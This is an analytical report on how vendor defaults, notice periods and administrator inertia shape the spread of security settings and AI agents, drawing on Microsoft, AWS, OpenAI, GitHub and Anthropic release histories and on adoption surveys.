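Microsoft began rolling out the block to preview users in April 2022. In July it reversed the block after some clients complained, and the reversal drew a backlash from security experts, The Record reported. Microsoft reinstated the block within weeks, and the main release began on 27 July. Companies on slower update schedules received it in October 2022 or January 2023.

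Proofpoint, which sells e-mail security, published the most widely cited measurement in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. It counted campaigns, meaning sets of malicious e-mails that its researchers had examined and grouped together. Attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using the more common, modern type of macro fell from just under 70 in October to a little over 21 in June.

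This is odd evidence for the default because, by June 2022, the block on modern macros had reached only preview users and cannot have stopped many attacks. Proofpoint thinks criminals reacted to the announcements, which is plausible, since a gang has little reason to invest in a method it knows will be blocked. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would block an older type of Excel macro, which may account for some of the fall. Chance could also have played a part, because a few large gangs dominate the monthly counts. One of them caused a spike in March and then went quiet in April.

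Later figures suggest the fall was real and lasting. IBM counted 93% fewer spam e-mails carrying macro documents in 2023 than a year earlier, and by that year macros "barely showed up in any research data", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

It is harder to establish whether fewer people suffered an attack. While macro campaigns fell by 66%, Proofpoint's count of campaigns using certain other file types rose by nearly 175%. The change in the combined total depends on how common those other campaigns were to begin with. If there had been 100 macro campaigns and 20 of the others, the total would have fallen from 120 to 89. With 60 of the others, it would have risen from 160 to 199. The total would have fallen only if there were initially fewer than about 38 other campaigns for every 100 with macros.

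A campaign count also doesn't measure how many people open the attachment. Making criminals abandon a reliable method may reduce the harm they do even if they send as much e-mail as before. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes gangs that had relied on predictable methods and now change them rapidly. This takes the gangs effort, but it also leaves defenders without familiar methods to defend against. The macro default clearly ended most macro attacks, but the published counts do not show how much harm it prevented overall.

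### Amazon's storage buckets

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stores customers' files in containers called buckets. When a customer makes a bucket public by mistake, anyone on the internet can read its files, and many large data leaks have happened this way.

In 2023, AWS added a default block on public access to new storage buckets. People sometimes describe this change as making new buckets private by default, but AWS's *Heads-Up* says they "have always been private by default". Before the change, a developer could open a private bucket to the public by writing a careless access rule. AWS now rejects such a rule unless someone with the right permission has removed the block, so a leak usually takes two mistakes.

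AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) says that buckets created by hand in the AWS console had come with the lock since 2018. The 2023 change extended it to buckets that developers create with code, and AWS (2023) reported that the change was in effect in every region by 28 April. It did not affect existing buckets.

Datadog's figures can't show what happened when the default changed, because its 2023 study came out in November, some seven months after the new default had reached every region. In that study 1.5% of buckets were public, and a year later 1.48% were. The share with a lock rose from 73% to 79% over the same period.

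Microsoft's cloud, Azure, is a better comparison. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, as Datadog was publishing its baseline. Over the following year, the share of public containers on Azure fell from 5% to 2.6%. Datadog thinks the new default is the likely reason, but new private containers would lower the share even if no public ones were closed. The number of containers would have had to grow by about 90% in a year to explain the whole fall, so some customers probably also closed old containers, or the mix of companies in Datadog's sample changed.

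Old storage remains the weak point. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reported that the use of locks was "plateauing" and that medical and financial records were still leaking. That year, the security company Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*.

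### How much do administrators leave alone?

A less famous AWS setting gives a more direct measure of how often administrators leave defaults unchanged. Each server on AWS can fetch temporary credentials for access to the customer's other systems. It can use an older method, which attackers can exploit to steal the credentials, or a newer one that is harder to abuse. For years, the older method stayed on unless administrators turned it off.

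In 2024 only 32% of servers had the older method turned off. Yet Datadog found that 70% had used only the newer one in the previous two weeks, so administrators could have secured another 38% of servers without disrupting anything those servers had done in that time. Some may have held back out of caution, because two weeks of logs might not include a payroll program that runs once a month, and they would be blamed for breaking it. Still, 38% is a lot of servers to leave exposed for the sake of rare cases.

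Of servers launched in the previous two weeks, 42% had the safer setting, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. AWS had begun to apply it by default to some new servers, and administrators seldom updated the old ones. Some 22% of organisations had the setting on none of their servers and 23% had it on all of them, so an average would describe neither group well.

Vendors can deal with this backlog by changing the setting for existing customers, as Microsoft did with logins, but that could break something people rely on. AWS avoided that risk by changing the default only for new buckets, so old ones stayed without a lock unless their owners added one. How quickly a new default reduces harm therefore depends heavily on how fast customers replace what they have. Companies create new servers all the time but may keep the same workspace for decades.

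Features that are off by default don't always stay off, because administrators sometimes turn them on. Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, can keep audit logs, which record who did what, but they are off by default. Datadog treats it as a failure that more than a quarter of these installations lacked the logs in 2024, but administrators had turned them on in the rest, somewhat under three quarters. The share of organisations that turned them on could be different, because a single team may run many installations from one template.

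The newest figures concern AI services directly. Azure's AI resources come by default with long-lived keys, which are non-expiring passwords for programs. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations using these resources keep this default. Only 17% of organisations that use Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent service, use its long-lived keys. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the Azure figure covers keys that developers could use and the Amazon figure covers keys they do use. But 97% is higher than either of Microsoft's retention figures for security defaults, and here inertia keeps the riskier setting in place.

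Years of advice about old keys have had little effect. Datadog found that the share of AWS user accounts with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The share rose similarly on Google Cloud but fell on Azure.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

The share of workspaces that kept Microsoft's security defaults, 80% to 94%, probably overstates the share that would leave a popular agent off. Employees may dislike the extra login step that a security default adds, but few want to keep the danger it removes. They may want an agent, however, and an administrator who leaves it off will keep getting requests from colleagues who have seen what it can do.

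Macros resemble agents more closely than logins do. A macro also carries out work on someone's behalf, and companies depended on macros when Microsoft blocked them. Complaints led Microsoft to lift the block for a few weeks. Once restored, the block stayed in place, perhaps partly because it allowed narrow exceptions. An administrator can approve macros from a particular publisher or let the finance department run them from a particular folder. Similarly, an administrator could allow an agent for only one department or with only a few tools.

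People object more to losing a tool than to never having had it, so withholding an agent will probably be easier at first than blocking macros, which employees already used. Protests may grow later as employees hear about the agent from colleagues elsewhere.

The evidence on inertia applies much better to agents that are on by default. Employees who want the agent don't need to ask for it, so only an administrator who is worried about it has a reason to act. The cloud keys that 97% of Azure organisations leave in place are a close match, because they are convenient for developers and carry a risk that few people notice. A reasonable starting assumption is that 80% to 95% of workspaces would leave such an agent on, with large companies towards the bottom of the range because they have staff to review new settings.

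The security cases barely narrow down how often agents that ship switched off will stay off. Before Microsoft intervened, nearly all business users went without multi-factor login, even when it was free, but only about a quarter of the Kubernetes installations went without audit logs. Depending on demand for an agent, the share that stays off could fall anywhere between those two figures, so a forecast needs evidence of what administrators have done with agents.

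Blocked use of agents could also shift elsewhere more easily than blocked macro attacks did. A criminal who can no longer use macros has to find another weakness and build an attack around it, while an employee who cannot use the company's agent may need only a personal account with another vendor.

A safer default should be more effective against mistakes than against attackers, who adapt. Someone who is stopped from accidentally exposing a storage bucket has no reason to look for another way to expose it. Similarly, a default that stops an agent from sending a confidential discount to the wrong customer should prevent that mistake, unless the employee takes the task to a different agent.

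The security analogy fits best for agent permissions that few employees would miss. A sales employee may badly want an agent to draft her replies, but she is unlikely to push for it to have access to personnel files. If the vendor leaves that access off, the administrator faces no pressure to turn it on, and inertia should protect the files much as it protected the logins.

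## How do AI companies switch agents on for their business customers?

If most administrators leave settings alone, an agent's spread depends heavily on the default its vendor chose. In 2025 and 2026, vendors released agents to business customers in three ways. Some agents were on immediately. Others switched on automatically after a notice period, a fixed time in which administrators could refuse them. The rest stayed off until an administrator enabled them.

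An agent with a notice period is off by default on launch day, but a few weeks later it is on in every workspace whose administrator did nothing. A reader of the announcement might therefore mistake it for a cautious release. In the earlier example, 100 workspaces would each use an agent for a full year if it were on from the start. If the vendor keeps it off for two weeks and no administrator acts, approved use falls from 100 workspace-years to about 96. If one administrator in ten refuses the agent, approved use falls to about 87. By comparison, approved use fell to 45 when the agent stayed off until someone enabled it.

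OpenAI and GitHub date their changes in public release notes, which makes it possible to measure how long their products stayed off:

| Product and announcement | Default | Notice period | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent for large customers, 8 August 2025 | Not stated | None stated | Individuals and small teams had it from 17 July |
| ChatGPT shared projects, 25 September 2025 | Off, then on from 23 October | 28 days | Administrators' role settings still applied |
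| ChatGPT workspace agents, 22 April 2026 | Off until enabled | None | Not offered at first to customers who manage their own encryption keys |
| ChatGPT Work, 9 July 2026 | Off, then on from 23 July | 14 days | Notice covered the web and mobile versions |
| GitHub Copilot models, late July 2026 | Unconfigured models on from 26 August | 28 days | Previews, open-weight models, models with data-retention conditions |
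| ChatGPT Computer History, 13 August 2026 | Off until enabled | None | Not offered in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK until 20 August |
| ChatGPT event-triggered tasks, 25 August 2026 | Off until enabled | None | Not for protected health information |
| GitHub Copilot features, 24 September 2026 | Unconfigured features on from 22 October | 28 days | Previews and a few settings about data |
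| ChatGPT dots, 4 November 2026 | Off, then on from 18 November, as announced | 14 days | None announced |

### From ChatGPT agent to dots

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could fill in web forms and edit spreadsheets, to individual subscribers and small teams on 17 July 2025. Customers on Enterprise and Edu, its plans for large organisations and universities, got it on 8 August. OpenAI did not say in its release notes whether the agent would be on or off for them, so this launch cannot be sorted into any of the three patterns.

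The wait gave large customers some time to prepare. OpenAI began letting Enterprise and Edu owners set permissions by role on the day individuals got the agent. A control specific to the agent followed on 4 September 2025, when owners could block it from particular websites, but only by asking OpenAI to set up the list. In September 2026, OpenAI added settings that let administrators write their own website rules for its desktop agents and allow or block particular programs.

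OpenAI's first notice period in this record was for shared projects, a feature more limited than an agent. Shared projects let colleagues give ChatGPT a common set of files and instructions. OpenAI kept them off for four weeks from 25 September 2025, then turned them on for every workspace that had not opted out. It repeated this process in June 2026 for an improved memory feature, with a shorter notice period of about two weeks for Enterprise administrators.

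ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July 2026, a much bigger change because it can carry a job through to a finished presentation or report. On the web and on phones, it was off for two weeks while administrators could opt out, a short window in a month when some may have been on holiday. On 23 July, OpenAI announced that Work was on for members unless an owner or administrator had turned it off.

OpenAI also left a gap in the notice period when it released a desktop app on 9 July without mentioning a preview period for that version. In the app, Work could use local files and programs with the user's permission.

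In November OpenAI used the same schedule for "dots", personal agents that can keep working on a task between conversations. OpenAI gave administrators from 4 to 18 November to enable dots early or opt out, after which dots would become available by default, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Administrators can choose who has a dot, see what it is connected to, and pause it. OpenAI had also given two weeks' notice before turning on its Microsoft Word add-in on 1 October, so by November two weeks was close to a standard notice period.

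Some releases skip the notice period because an existing permission covers them. When GPT-6 reached Enterprise chat in October 2026, OpenAI attached it to the access setting for an earlier model, GPT-6 Sol, and said there would be no new preview. Administrators who had allowed the earlier model had in effect allowed the later one. The Apple Messages plugin, which can send texts from a Mac, came under the existing control for letting ChatGPT operate the computer. These releases are "on at once" for customers who gave the older permission, though nobody asked them about the new function.

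### What OpenAI left off

Public publishing in ChatGPT Sites is the clearest case of a feature that stayed off by default. ChatGPT Sites lets employees build a website or small internal tool by describing it. In July 2026, OpenAI let Enterprise customers publish these sites to anyone with the address, but only after an administrator enabled the feature. OpenAI confirmed in August, and again on 15 October, 14 weeks after the feature's release, that it was still off by default.

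Event-triggered tasks can start from a Gmail message, a Slack message or a code change on GitHub. With permission for these tasks turned on, an e-mail from a stranger could start the sales agent. Similarly, this permission was off by default on 25 August 2026, and OpenAI had announced no change by 4 November.

Computer History records what a member does in selected Mac apps and websites, as a log of events rather than screenshots, so that ChatGPT can use it as context. An administrator has to grant access by role, and each member then has to opt in.

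Connections to company data have stayed off by default the longest. OpenAI launched connections to services such as Google Drive and SharePoint in June 2025, off by default, and was still releasing new ones that way in March 2026. That month it also let ChatGPT draft e-mails and create documents in Google and Microsoft apps, but administrators had to enable those actions for each app.

This limits the effect of the switch to Work, because an agent that turns on by itself in a workspace with no connected apps can reach little of the company's data. The sales employee's agent could do much more on its first day if an administrator had approved Gmail for ordinary chat a year earlier. Two workspaces whose administrators did nothing in July 2026 could therefore have ended up with very different risks, depending on decisions made before Work existed.

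A feature can also be off by default for only a short time, even when the company sets no end date. Plugin sharing lets employees pass tools they have built for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to colleagues. On 21 May 2026, OpenAI said that the feature was off for Enterprise customers and that they would have to contact OpenAI to get it. OpenAI gave no date for changing this, but on 5 June the feature was on by default for eligible Enterprise workspaces.

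When OpenAI announces an end date, the feature stays off by default for two to four weeks. Without one, the periods range from 15 days to nearly ten months. Most of these are minimums, because the setting was still off when OpenAI last mentioned it, so averaging them as if they were complete would understate how long off defaults last.

### GitHub's reversal

GitHub went from treating an administrator's silence as a refusal to treating it as permission, and it did so in under a year.

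In November 2025, GitHub corrected how it handled enterprise policies that had been left unconfigured. It said the intended result was "Disabled" and that policies would "remain restricted unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". To avoid disruption, GitHub let organisations keep features they had already enabled under an unconfigured policy, but if they later turned a feature off, they needed the enterprise's permission to turn it back on.

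The first move the other way came in February 2026, when GitHub removed the settings step that individual subscribers had needed to complete before using a new model. GitHub said the change was meant to reduce friction (*Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users*, 2026).

Next, in July, GitHub announced a default model policy for business customers, whose administrators had until then turned on each new model by hand. GitHub began enforcing the policy on 26 August, after 28 days' notice, and phased it in until 1 September.

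The policy also applies to models released after August. According to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*, every new model starts out unconfigured. An administrator who ignores the policy once therefore also allows future models, unless they are exempt. GitHub recommends that administrators follow its announcements and choose a setting for each new model.

A month later, in September, GitHub announced "a new global default policy" for finished Copilot features and some functions of the programs where people use Copilot. It again gave administrators 28 days to configure the policy. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) dates the notice to 24 September and the change to 22 October. Administrators could choose Enabled, Disabled or "Let organizations decide", and the default was Enabled. GitHub later announced that it was applying the policy gradually,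 so customers' settings did not all change on the same day.

Features can still turn on when an administrator delegates the decision. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a consultancy's guide for administrators, warned that under "Let organizations decide", an organisation's unconfigured settings follow the default. If the organisation's owner also does nothing, the features turn on.

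The new policy applied to two settings that GitHub named individually, one for Copilot's code review and one for MCP servers. These servers connect an AI system to outside tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Convective said the MCP setting had the most reach and advised companies never to leave it to a default. Convective has an interest in saying so because it sells help with AI settings, but the point is sound. Code review produces comments on a programmer's work, while an MCP server might let Copilot read or change records in a customer database, depending on what the developer connects.

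Before the change, GitHub tried to warn people with a banner on the policy page that showed how many settings were still unconfigured. Digital Matters found that GitHub had not published a complete list of the affected features, so the banner was the best available guide. But administrators had to open the policy page to see it, and the people most affected were those who hadn't been making choices there.

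The administrators I would worry about are not only the inattentive ones.

In November 2025, someone who wanted a feature off could reasonably have left it unconfigured, because GitHub had just said this would keep it restricted. Eleven months later, the feature was turned on because it was still unconfigured.

GitHub still follows the old rule for at least one feature, which indexes code stored outside GitHub so that Copilot can search it. If that feature's setting is unconfigured, GitHub treats it as disabled.

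Another change could make it harder for administrators to give employees chat without an agent. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that a single policy would control its cloud agent and two versions of Copilot Chat.

### What GitHub exempted

GitHub published its exemptions without explaining most of them, so the reasons have to be worked out from what they have in common.

An administrator who has explicitly turned a model off may have done so because of a contract or a security review, and GitHub cannot see the reason. Overriding that choice could put the customer in breach of its obligations. It would also make the other settings on the page unreliable as a record of what the customer had decided.

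GitHub keeps features opt-in only while they are unfinished previews. According to Digital Matters, any choice an administrator made about a preview carries over when GitHub declares the feature finished. If nobody made a choice, the finished feature follows the default.

GitHub said that any model requiring data retention would be off by default. It exempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from being switched on automatically because its data retention agreement did not cover that model. Switching on such a model automatically could let another company keep a customer's code on terms the customer had never accepted.

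GitHub's treatment of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is harder to explain. Publishing the parameters does not by itself make a model more dangerous to use through GitHub. The examples in GitHub's documentation are DeepSeek and two versions of Kimi, all made by Chinese companies, so customers' purchasing rules may matter more than openness. This is a guess, because GitHub gives no reason.

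GitHub also did not automatically enable two policies that restrict Copilot to models meeting data-location or US government security requirements. Doing so would have left customers with fewer models. It also exempted a setting that stores a developer's local sessions in the cloud, presumably again because of concerns about data.

### Different defaults for different customers

Anthropic released two agents that were on by default for business customers: Cowork, which works with files and connected apps, and Claude in Chrome, which acts on websites in the user's browser. It left both off for organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, so a hospital that never changes its settings has neither agent.

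Google's default setting for Gemini Enterprise agents is also on, and it lets agents request access to any of an organisation's Workspace data. This is broader than OpenAI's approach, in which the agent may be on while its connections are off.

In January 2026, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Office. It left them off in the European Union, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association unless an administrator opted in, probably because Anthropic's models then fell outside Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the region. This default concerned the choice of model supplier rather than the release of an agent, but Copilot's agents can run on Anthropic's models.

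Defaults also vary with the size of the customer. Individuals usually get new functions first, with no administrator deciding whether to allow them. In November 2025, OpenAI said that connections to outside services were off by default on its Enterprise plan and on by default on Business, its plan for smaller companies. Small firms are the least likely to have a professional administrator, so OpenAI gave the more permissive default to the business customers least equipped to review it. An off default, however, might leave a small firm without a useful tool indefinitely because nobody there knows how to turn it on.

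### Why vendors choose one pattern over another

GitHub writes in its documentation that it turns models and features on so that users get the latest ones "without the need for administrator intervention". This benefits customers, and it also helps GitHub, which wants people to use its products.

Vendors have a financial reason to switch features on by default, especially when they charge by use, because a feature that nobody has enabled then earns nothing. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reports that two Microsoft coding models, MAI Code 2 and a faster version, arrived in Copilot on 17 November 2026. They switched on automatically for business customers who had kept the default, and GitHub bills for them by usage. OpenAI also charges for its Word add-in by how much text the model processes.

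But revenue cannot explain every default. OpenAI planned to charge for workspace agents, which teams build to handle repeated tasks, and still launched them turned off by default. If it had cared only about usage, it would have turned them on.

A less obvious reason for turning features on by default is that it reduces support work. GitHub is retiring ten Copilot models between 16 November and 18 December 2026. If the default is on, the suggested replacements appear automatically. If an administrator has turned it off, someone must enable each replacement, or developers will find their usual model gone and its suggested replacement unavailable. The on default therefore leaves GitHub with fewer confused developers. KBY Technologies points out that the customers most likely to have to enable replacements themselves are those who reviewed their AI tools most carefully. They must repeat this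 work with each round of retirements, and it grows as vendors replace models faster.

Legal risk explains the exceptions better than it explains the main defaults. Anthropic's health-privacy exception and Microsoft's regional one both follow legal or contractual boundaries. OpenAI told healthcare customers not to use event-triggered tasks for protected health information, because its agreement with them does not cover those tasks. Dots, by contrast, are eligible for use under HIPAA in covered workspaces, according to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, and healthcare customers got the same two-week schedule as everyone else.

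Vendors may also hold a function back because they don't yet know how it will go wrong. In May 2026 an Enterprise customer that wanted Codex to operate Windows programs had to ask its OpenAI representative for early access. OpenAI released the function to Enterprise plans 13 days later. Early access limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, and the customers who ask for it are more likely to watch the function closely.

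A notice period is a compromise between these pressures. The vendor gets nearly all the use it would have had from switching the agent on at once, and customers with a legal or security objection get a chance to refuse. But the notice only helps if an administrator can identify the objection in the time allowed. Two weeks is enough to discover that a contract forbids an agent, but rarely enough to find out how the agent behaves in a company's own systems.

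### Do riskier functions stay off longer?

OpenAI's history is the best test of this because one company made all the decisions and dated them. The table gives examples of harms that could plausibly occur, not incidents that OpenAI reported.

| OpenAI function | What a mistake could do | Time off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Improved memory | Bring outdated context into an answer | About 2 weeks |
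| Word add-in | Spoil a document | 2 weeks |
| ChatGPT Work | Take a wrong action in a connected app | 2 weeks |
| Dots | Take a wrong action while the user is away | 2 weeks, as announced |
| Shared projects | Show a file to the wrong colleague | 4 weeks |
| Event-triggered tasks | Act on a malicious incoming message | At least 10 weeks |
| Public publishing of Sites | Show company data to anyone | At least 14 weeks |
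| Connections to company data | Give an agent confidential files | Nearly 10 months or more |

The idea has some support, because the functions at the bottom are riskier than most of those at the top. OpenAI has been slowest to switch on the functions that let outsiders in or company data out. These are close to the conditions for the "lethal trifecta" described earlier.

Among functions with a notice period, the length of the notice doesn't increase with risk. A Word add-in and an agent that works unattended both got two weeks, while shared projects, which are less risky than either Work or dots, got four. OpenAI seems to decide how cautious to be when it chooses between setting a notice period and leaving a function off by default with no end date. The length of the notice period then looks like a matter of routine.

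GitHub's notice periods don't reflect risk either. It gave administrators 28 days' notice for both a new choice of model and the policy on outside tool servers. Yet a tool server can give Copilot new powers, while a new model usually just changes how well Copilot uses the ones it has. GitHub's exemptions distinguish between risks more than its notice periods do, but most of them concern data and contracts rather than what an agent can do.

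OpenAI may also leave features off by default for long periods out of legal caution, and the match with risk may be a coincidence. Computer History, which logs what employees do at work, provides limited evidence against this. OpenAI at first withheld it from Europe, then made it available there a week later, which suggests that any regional obstacle had gone. It still remained off by default everywhere, so legal clearance evidently wasn't enough for OpenAI to switch it on. OpenAI also had good reason to expect employees to object to the logging.

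Defaults differ at least as much between vendors as between functions. OpenAI spent most of a year releasing data connections switched off, while Google let agents request any Workspace data by default. A function's vendor and intended customers therefore predict its default better than its level of risk does. A forecast for a new agent should start from the vendor's last few releases on the same plan, and should treat an agent with a notice period as switched on from the day that period ends.

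## What do administrators do when the decision is theirs?

When a vendor leaves an agent off indefinitely, the agent spreads only as fast as customers approve it. By mid-2026 nearly nine in ten large American companies had let at least a few employees try agents, but only about half said they had gone beyond a pilot. It is harder to establish how many employees use the agents, because most published figures come from executives describing their own companies.

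### How many companies have let agents in?

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on AI, surveys executives every quarter at American companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The share who said their company had deployed AI agents rose, fell and rose again:

| | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had deployed agents | 11% | 33% | 42% | 26% | 54% | 53% |

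The early rise was probably real, but a company needed only one agent in one department to be counted. HRO Today's *Business Leaders Preparing for Agentic AI Transformation*, which reported the 33%, and KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), which reported the 42%, both counted companies that had deployed "at least some agents".

KPMG denied that the fall to 26% was a retreat, though it looks like one. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), Steve Chase, who leads the firm's AI work, said that companies were "professionalizing" their agents and had adopted stricter definitions of what counts as an agent.

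The next survey supports him. As deployment rebounded to 54%, the share of companies piloting agents fell from 62% to 30%, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026). Pilots and deployments together covered 88% of companies in late 2025, 84% in early 2026 and 88% again that spring. The total hardly changed while the split between pilots and deployments changed a great deal, so many executives were probably relabelling the same projects, though some pilots surely did become full deployments.

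Chance is a weaker explanation for the 16-point fall. KPMG reported 130 fourth-quarter respondents, although its tables add up to 305. With random samples of 130 in both quarters, a fall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But KPMG's samples are not random, and a different mix of companies could also have contributed to the fall.

The combined figure is better for forecasting whether administrators will enable agents, because they have to enable an agent before anyone can pilot it. The figure covers agents of every kind, so the share of companies that enable any particular agent must be lower. In a pilot, the agent may be on for only 20 people out of 20,000.

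Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) shows how much a survey's wording matters. In August and September 2025, when KPMG was reporting 42%, Deloitte asked 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries how extensively their companies used agents. Only 23% answered "moderately" or more. Deloitte's sample was also broader than KPMG's, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. About 74% of respondents expected their companies to reach at least moderate use within two years, though this is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

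There are fewer figures on outright blocking than on partial restrictions. In late 2025, 60% of KPMG's respondents said they kept agents away from sensitive data unless a person was overseeing them. A quarter later, 43% had identified high-risk uses in which an agent may not make decisions on its own. KPMG (2026) reported that the share requiring a person to validate agents' output had reached 63%, up from 22% a year earlier. Executives were describing how they manage risk over the coming months, so some of these restrictions may have been plans. The figures suggest that companies usually respond to a worrying agent by narrowing its permissions, so these companies would still count as ones that "allow" agents.

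### What does permission do to use?

Leaders in Deloitte's survey reported that just under 60% of workers had approved access to AI tools, up from under 40% a year earlier. Fewer than 60% of those with access used the tools in their daily work, so daily users made up at most about 36% of all workers, including people who only used a chatbot.

KPMG's June 2026 figures on employees come from a survey of 204 executives and no employees. Its slides state that "one in five employees" resist AI agents and that 43% show some level of adoption, but the 43% is the share of executives who think their staff are taking to agents. That share was 55% three months earlier.

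Usage logs avoid this problem. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months, starting in late 2023 at the earliest. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which at the time could summarise e-mails and meetings and draft text. Copilot was closer to a chatbot than to an agent, but like many agents now, it was added to software people already used.

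More than 90% of those who received Copilot tried it. Weekly use peaked at 55% and was about 37% in the last two months, even though opening it once was enough to count. A survey asking whether people had "used" Copilot would have produced a figure more than twice the logged share for a typical week.

Copilot use varied widely between the firms. Workers with a licence used it in 6.3% of weeks on average at the least active firm and 75% at the most active. A worker's firm explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for their earlier habits with e-mail, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for their industry. All these workers had permission, so something else about the employer mattered. Dillon and colleagues suspect training or management, which they could not measure.

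Evidence on what that something might be comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, such as accounting, law and software development. They did so in late 2024 and asked both about chatbot use and about what the employer had done to promote it:

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
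|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | About 40% | About 7% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Employer support appears to have the largest effect on whether people have ever tried a chatbot, which is the least important measure in the table. In the most supportive workplaces, nearly everyone had tried one, but fewer than a third used one every day. Many people also start without any encouragement from their employer (40% in the top row), sometimes with tools it never approved.

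Encouragement may also narrow the differences between groups of workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that employers' investments reduced demographic gaps in who takes up chatbots.

Neither study proves that encouragement causes use. Dillon and colleagues can make a causal claim about access because licences were assigned at random. They found that getting Copilot cut the time people spent on e-mail by 1.3 hours a week. But firms were not randomly assigned to train their staff, so the gap between 6.3% and 75% could reflect the kind of work people did or how keen they already were.

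The Danish comparison has the same weakness, since employers may encourage chatbots because their staff already use them. Workers who like chatbots may also be more likely to notice and remember the encouragement. A better test would give an agent to every team in a company and randomly choose which managers promote it.

Even so, the two studies together make it doubtful that permission automatically leads to use. Suppose half of companies deploy an agent and offer it to 60% of their staff, and 37% of those people use it in a given week. Then only 11% of employees across all the companies would use it that week. The inputs come from different products and years, so the 11% is only an illustration, but any forecast that starts from "half of companies have deployed agents" needs a similar downward adjustment.

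### How does a company approve an agent?

If the sales department asks for the agent in the earlier example, security staff would typically check which mailboxes and files it can reach and what it can do with them. Lawyers would check whether the company's contracts let the vendor process customer data. If neither group objects, a pilot group tries the agent for a while. The administrator then gives more people access based on their roles and sets a spending limit.

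Administrators mostly have to do things in the right order. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* tells them to create groups of employees in the company's login system, turn Cowork on for the organisation, create roles that include it, and assign those roles to the groups. They should require the company login only after testing this setup. Requiring it too early locks out everyone whose account is not ready, and the administrator cannot undo this without help.

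Vendors also decide whether a reviewer can approve an agent in parts. Anthropic lets a company turn Cowork on for specific teams and widen access later. But according to its guide *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the same switch also turns on plugins, and administrators cannot restrict projects, which are workspaces with their own files and memory. A security team with doubts about plugins therefore has to accept them or refuse Cowork entirely. OpenAI separates more of these decisions. According to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, permission to install a plugin does not by itself give access to the underlying app.

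Companies that build their own agents also tend to proceed in stages. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners, using AI models to extract the themes and people to check them. Teams described starting with simple tasks, testing heavily and giving the agent more autonomy as it proved reliable. Their early deployments had often run into unstable tools, trouble connecting the agent to existing systems, or tasks the business had little need for. People usually give conference talks about work that succeeded, so failed projects are probably under-represented.

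There is little evidence on how long approval takes. Deloitte warns that a project expected to take three months can take 18 once problems connecting it to other systems emerge. This is an illustration, not a measured average, and it describes projects that need new infrastructure, security reviews, compliance checks and monitoring. Turning on a vendor's finished agent should be quicker. Still, only a quarter of the leaders in Deloitte's survey said their company had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into regular use, while 54% expected to reach that level within six months.

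Executives mostly name obstacles other than administrator settings. In KPMG's survey of spring 2026, 58% cited the readiness of their data as a challenge in deploying agents, 43% a lack of people skilled at overseeing them, and 38% the complexity of the systems. In late 2025, complexity was the most common answer, at 65%, and 45% cited inconsistent use across the organisation. When KPMG asked about AI strategy as a whole, however, 80% named cybersecurity as a barrier. Security objections may therefore block some agents before deployment, which would keep those cases out of the answers about deployment challenges.

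A review that takes even two months is longer than the notice periods that OpenAI and GitHub give. A careful company then has to either refuse the agent for now and reconsider it later, or let it switch on before the review is finished.

### Usage charges as a second barrier

An agent can pass every review and still cost too much to keep running. Vendors measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent uses many of them as it plans, opens files and checks its work. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* warns administrators that a single Cowork task can use many more tokens than a chat. An employer that bases its budget for an agent on its chatbot bills is likely to underestimate the cost.

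KPMG surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories for its *Global AI Pulse* (2026), and 49% said their organisation had scaled back or delayed agents because the expected costs began to outweigh the value. About another fifth had questioned a deployment without changing it. The survey question gave cost as the reason, so some respondents may have blamed cost for delays that had several causes. Companies that scaled agents back may also have kept them for the teams that benefit most, so the 49% does not mean that half of organisations switched agents off.

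In the same survey, 54% of organisations included a cost review when approving AI projects, and 40% had set budgets for usage or tokens, but only 35% could fully see what their AI systems cost to run. Among the large American companies in KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), that share was 26%.

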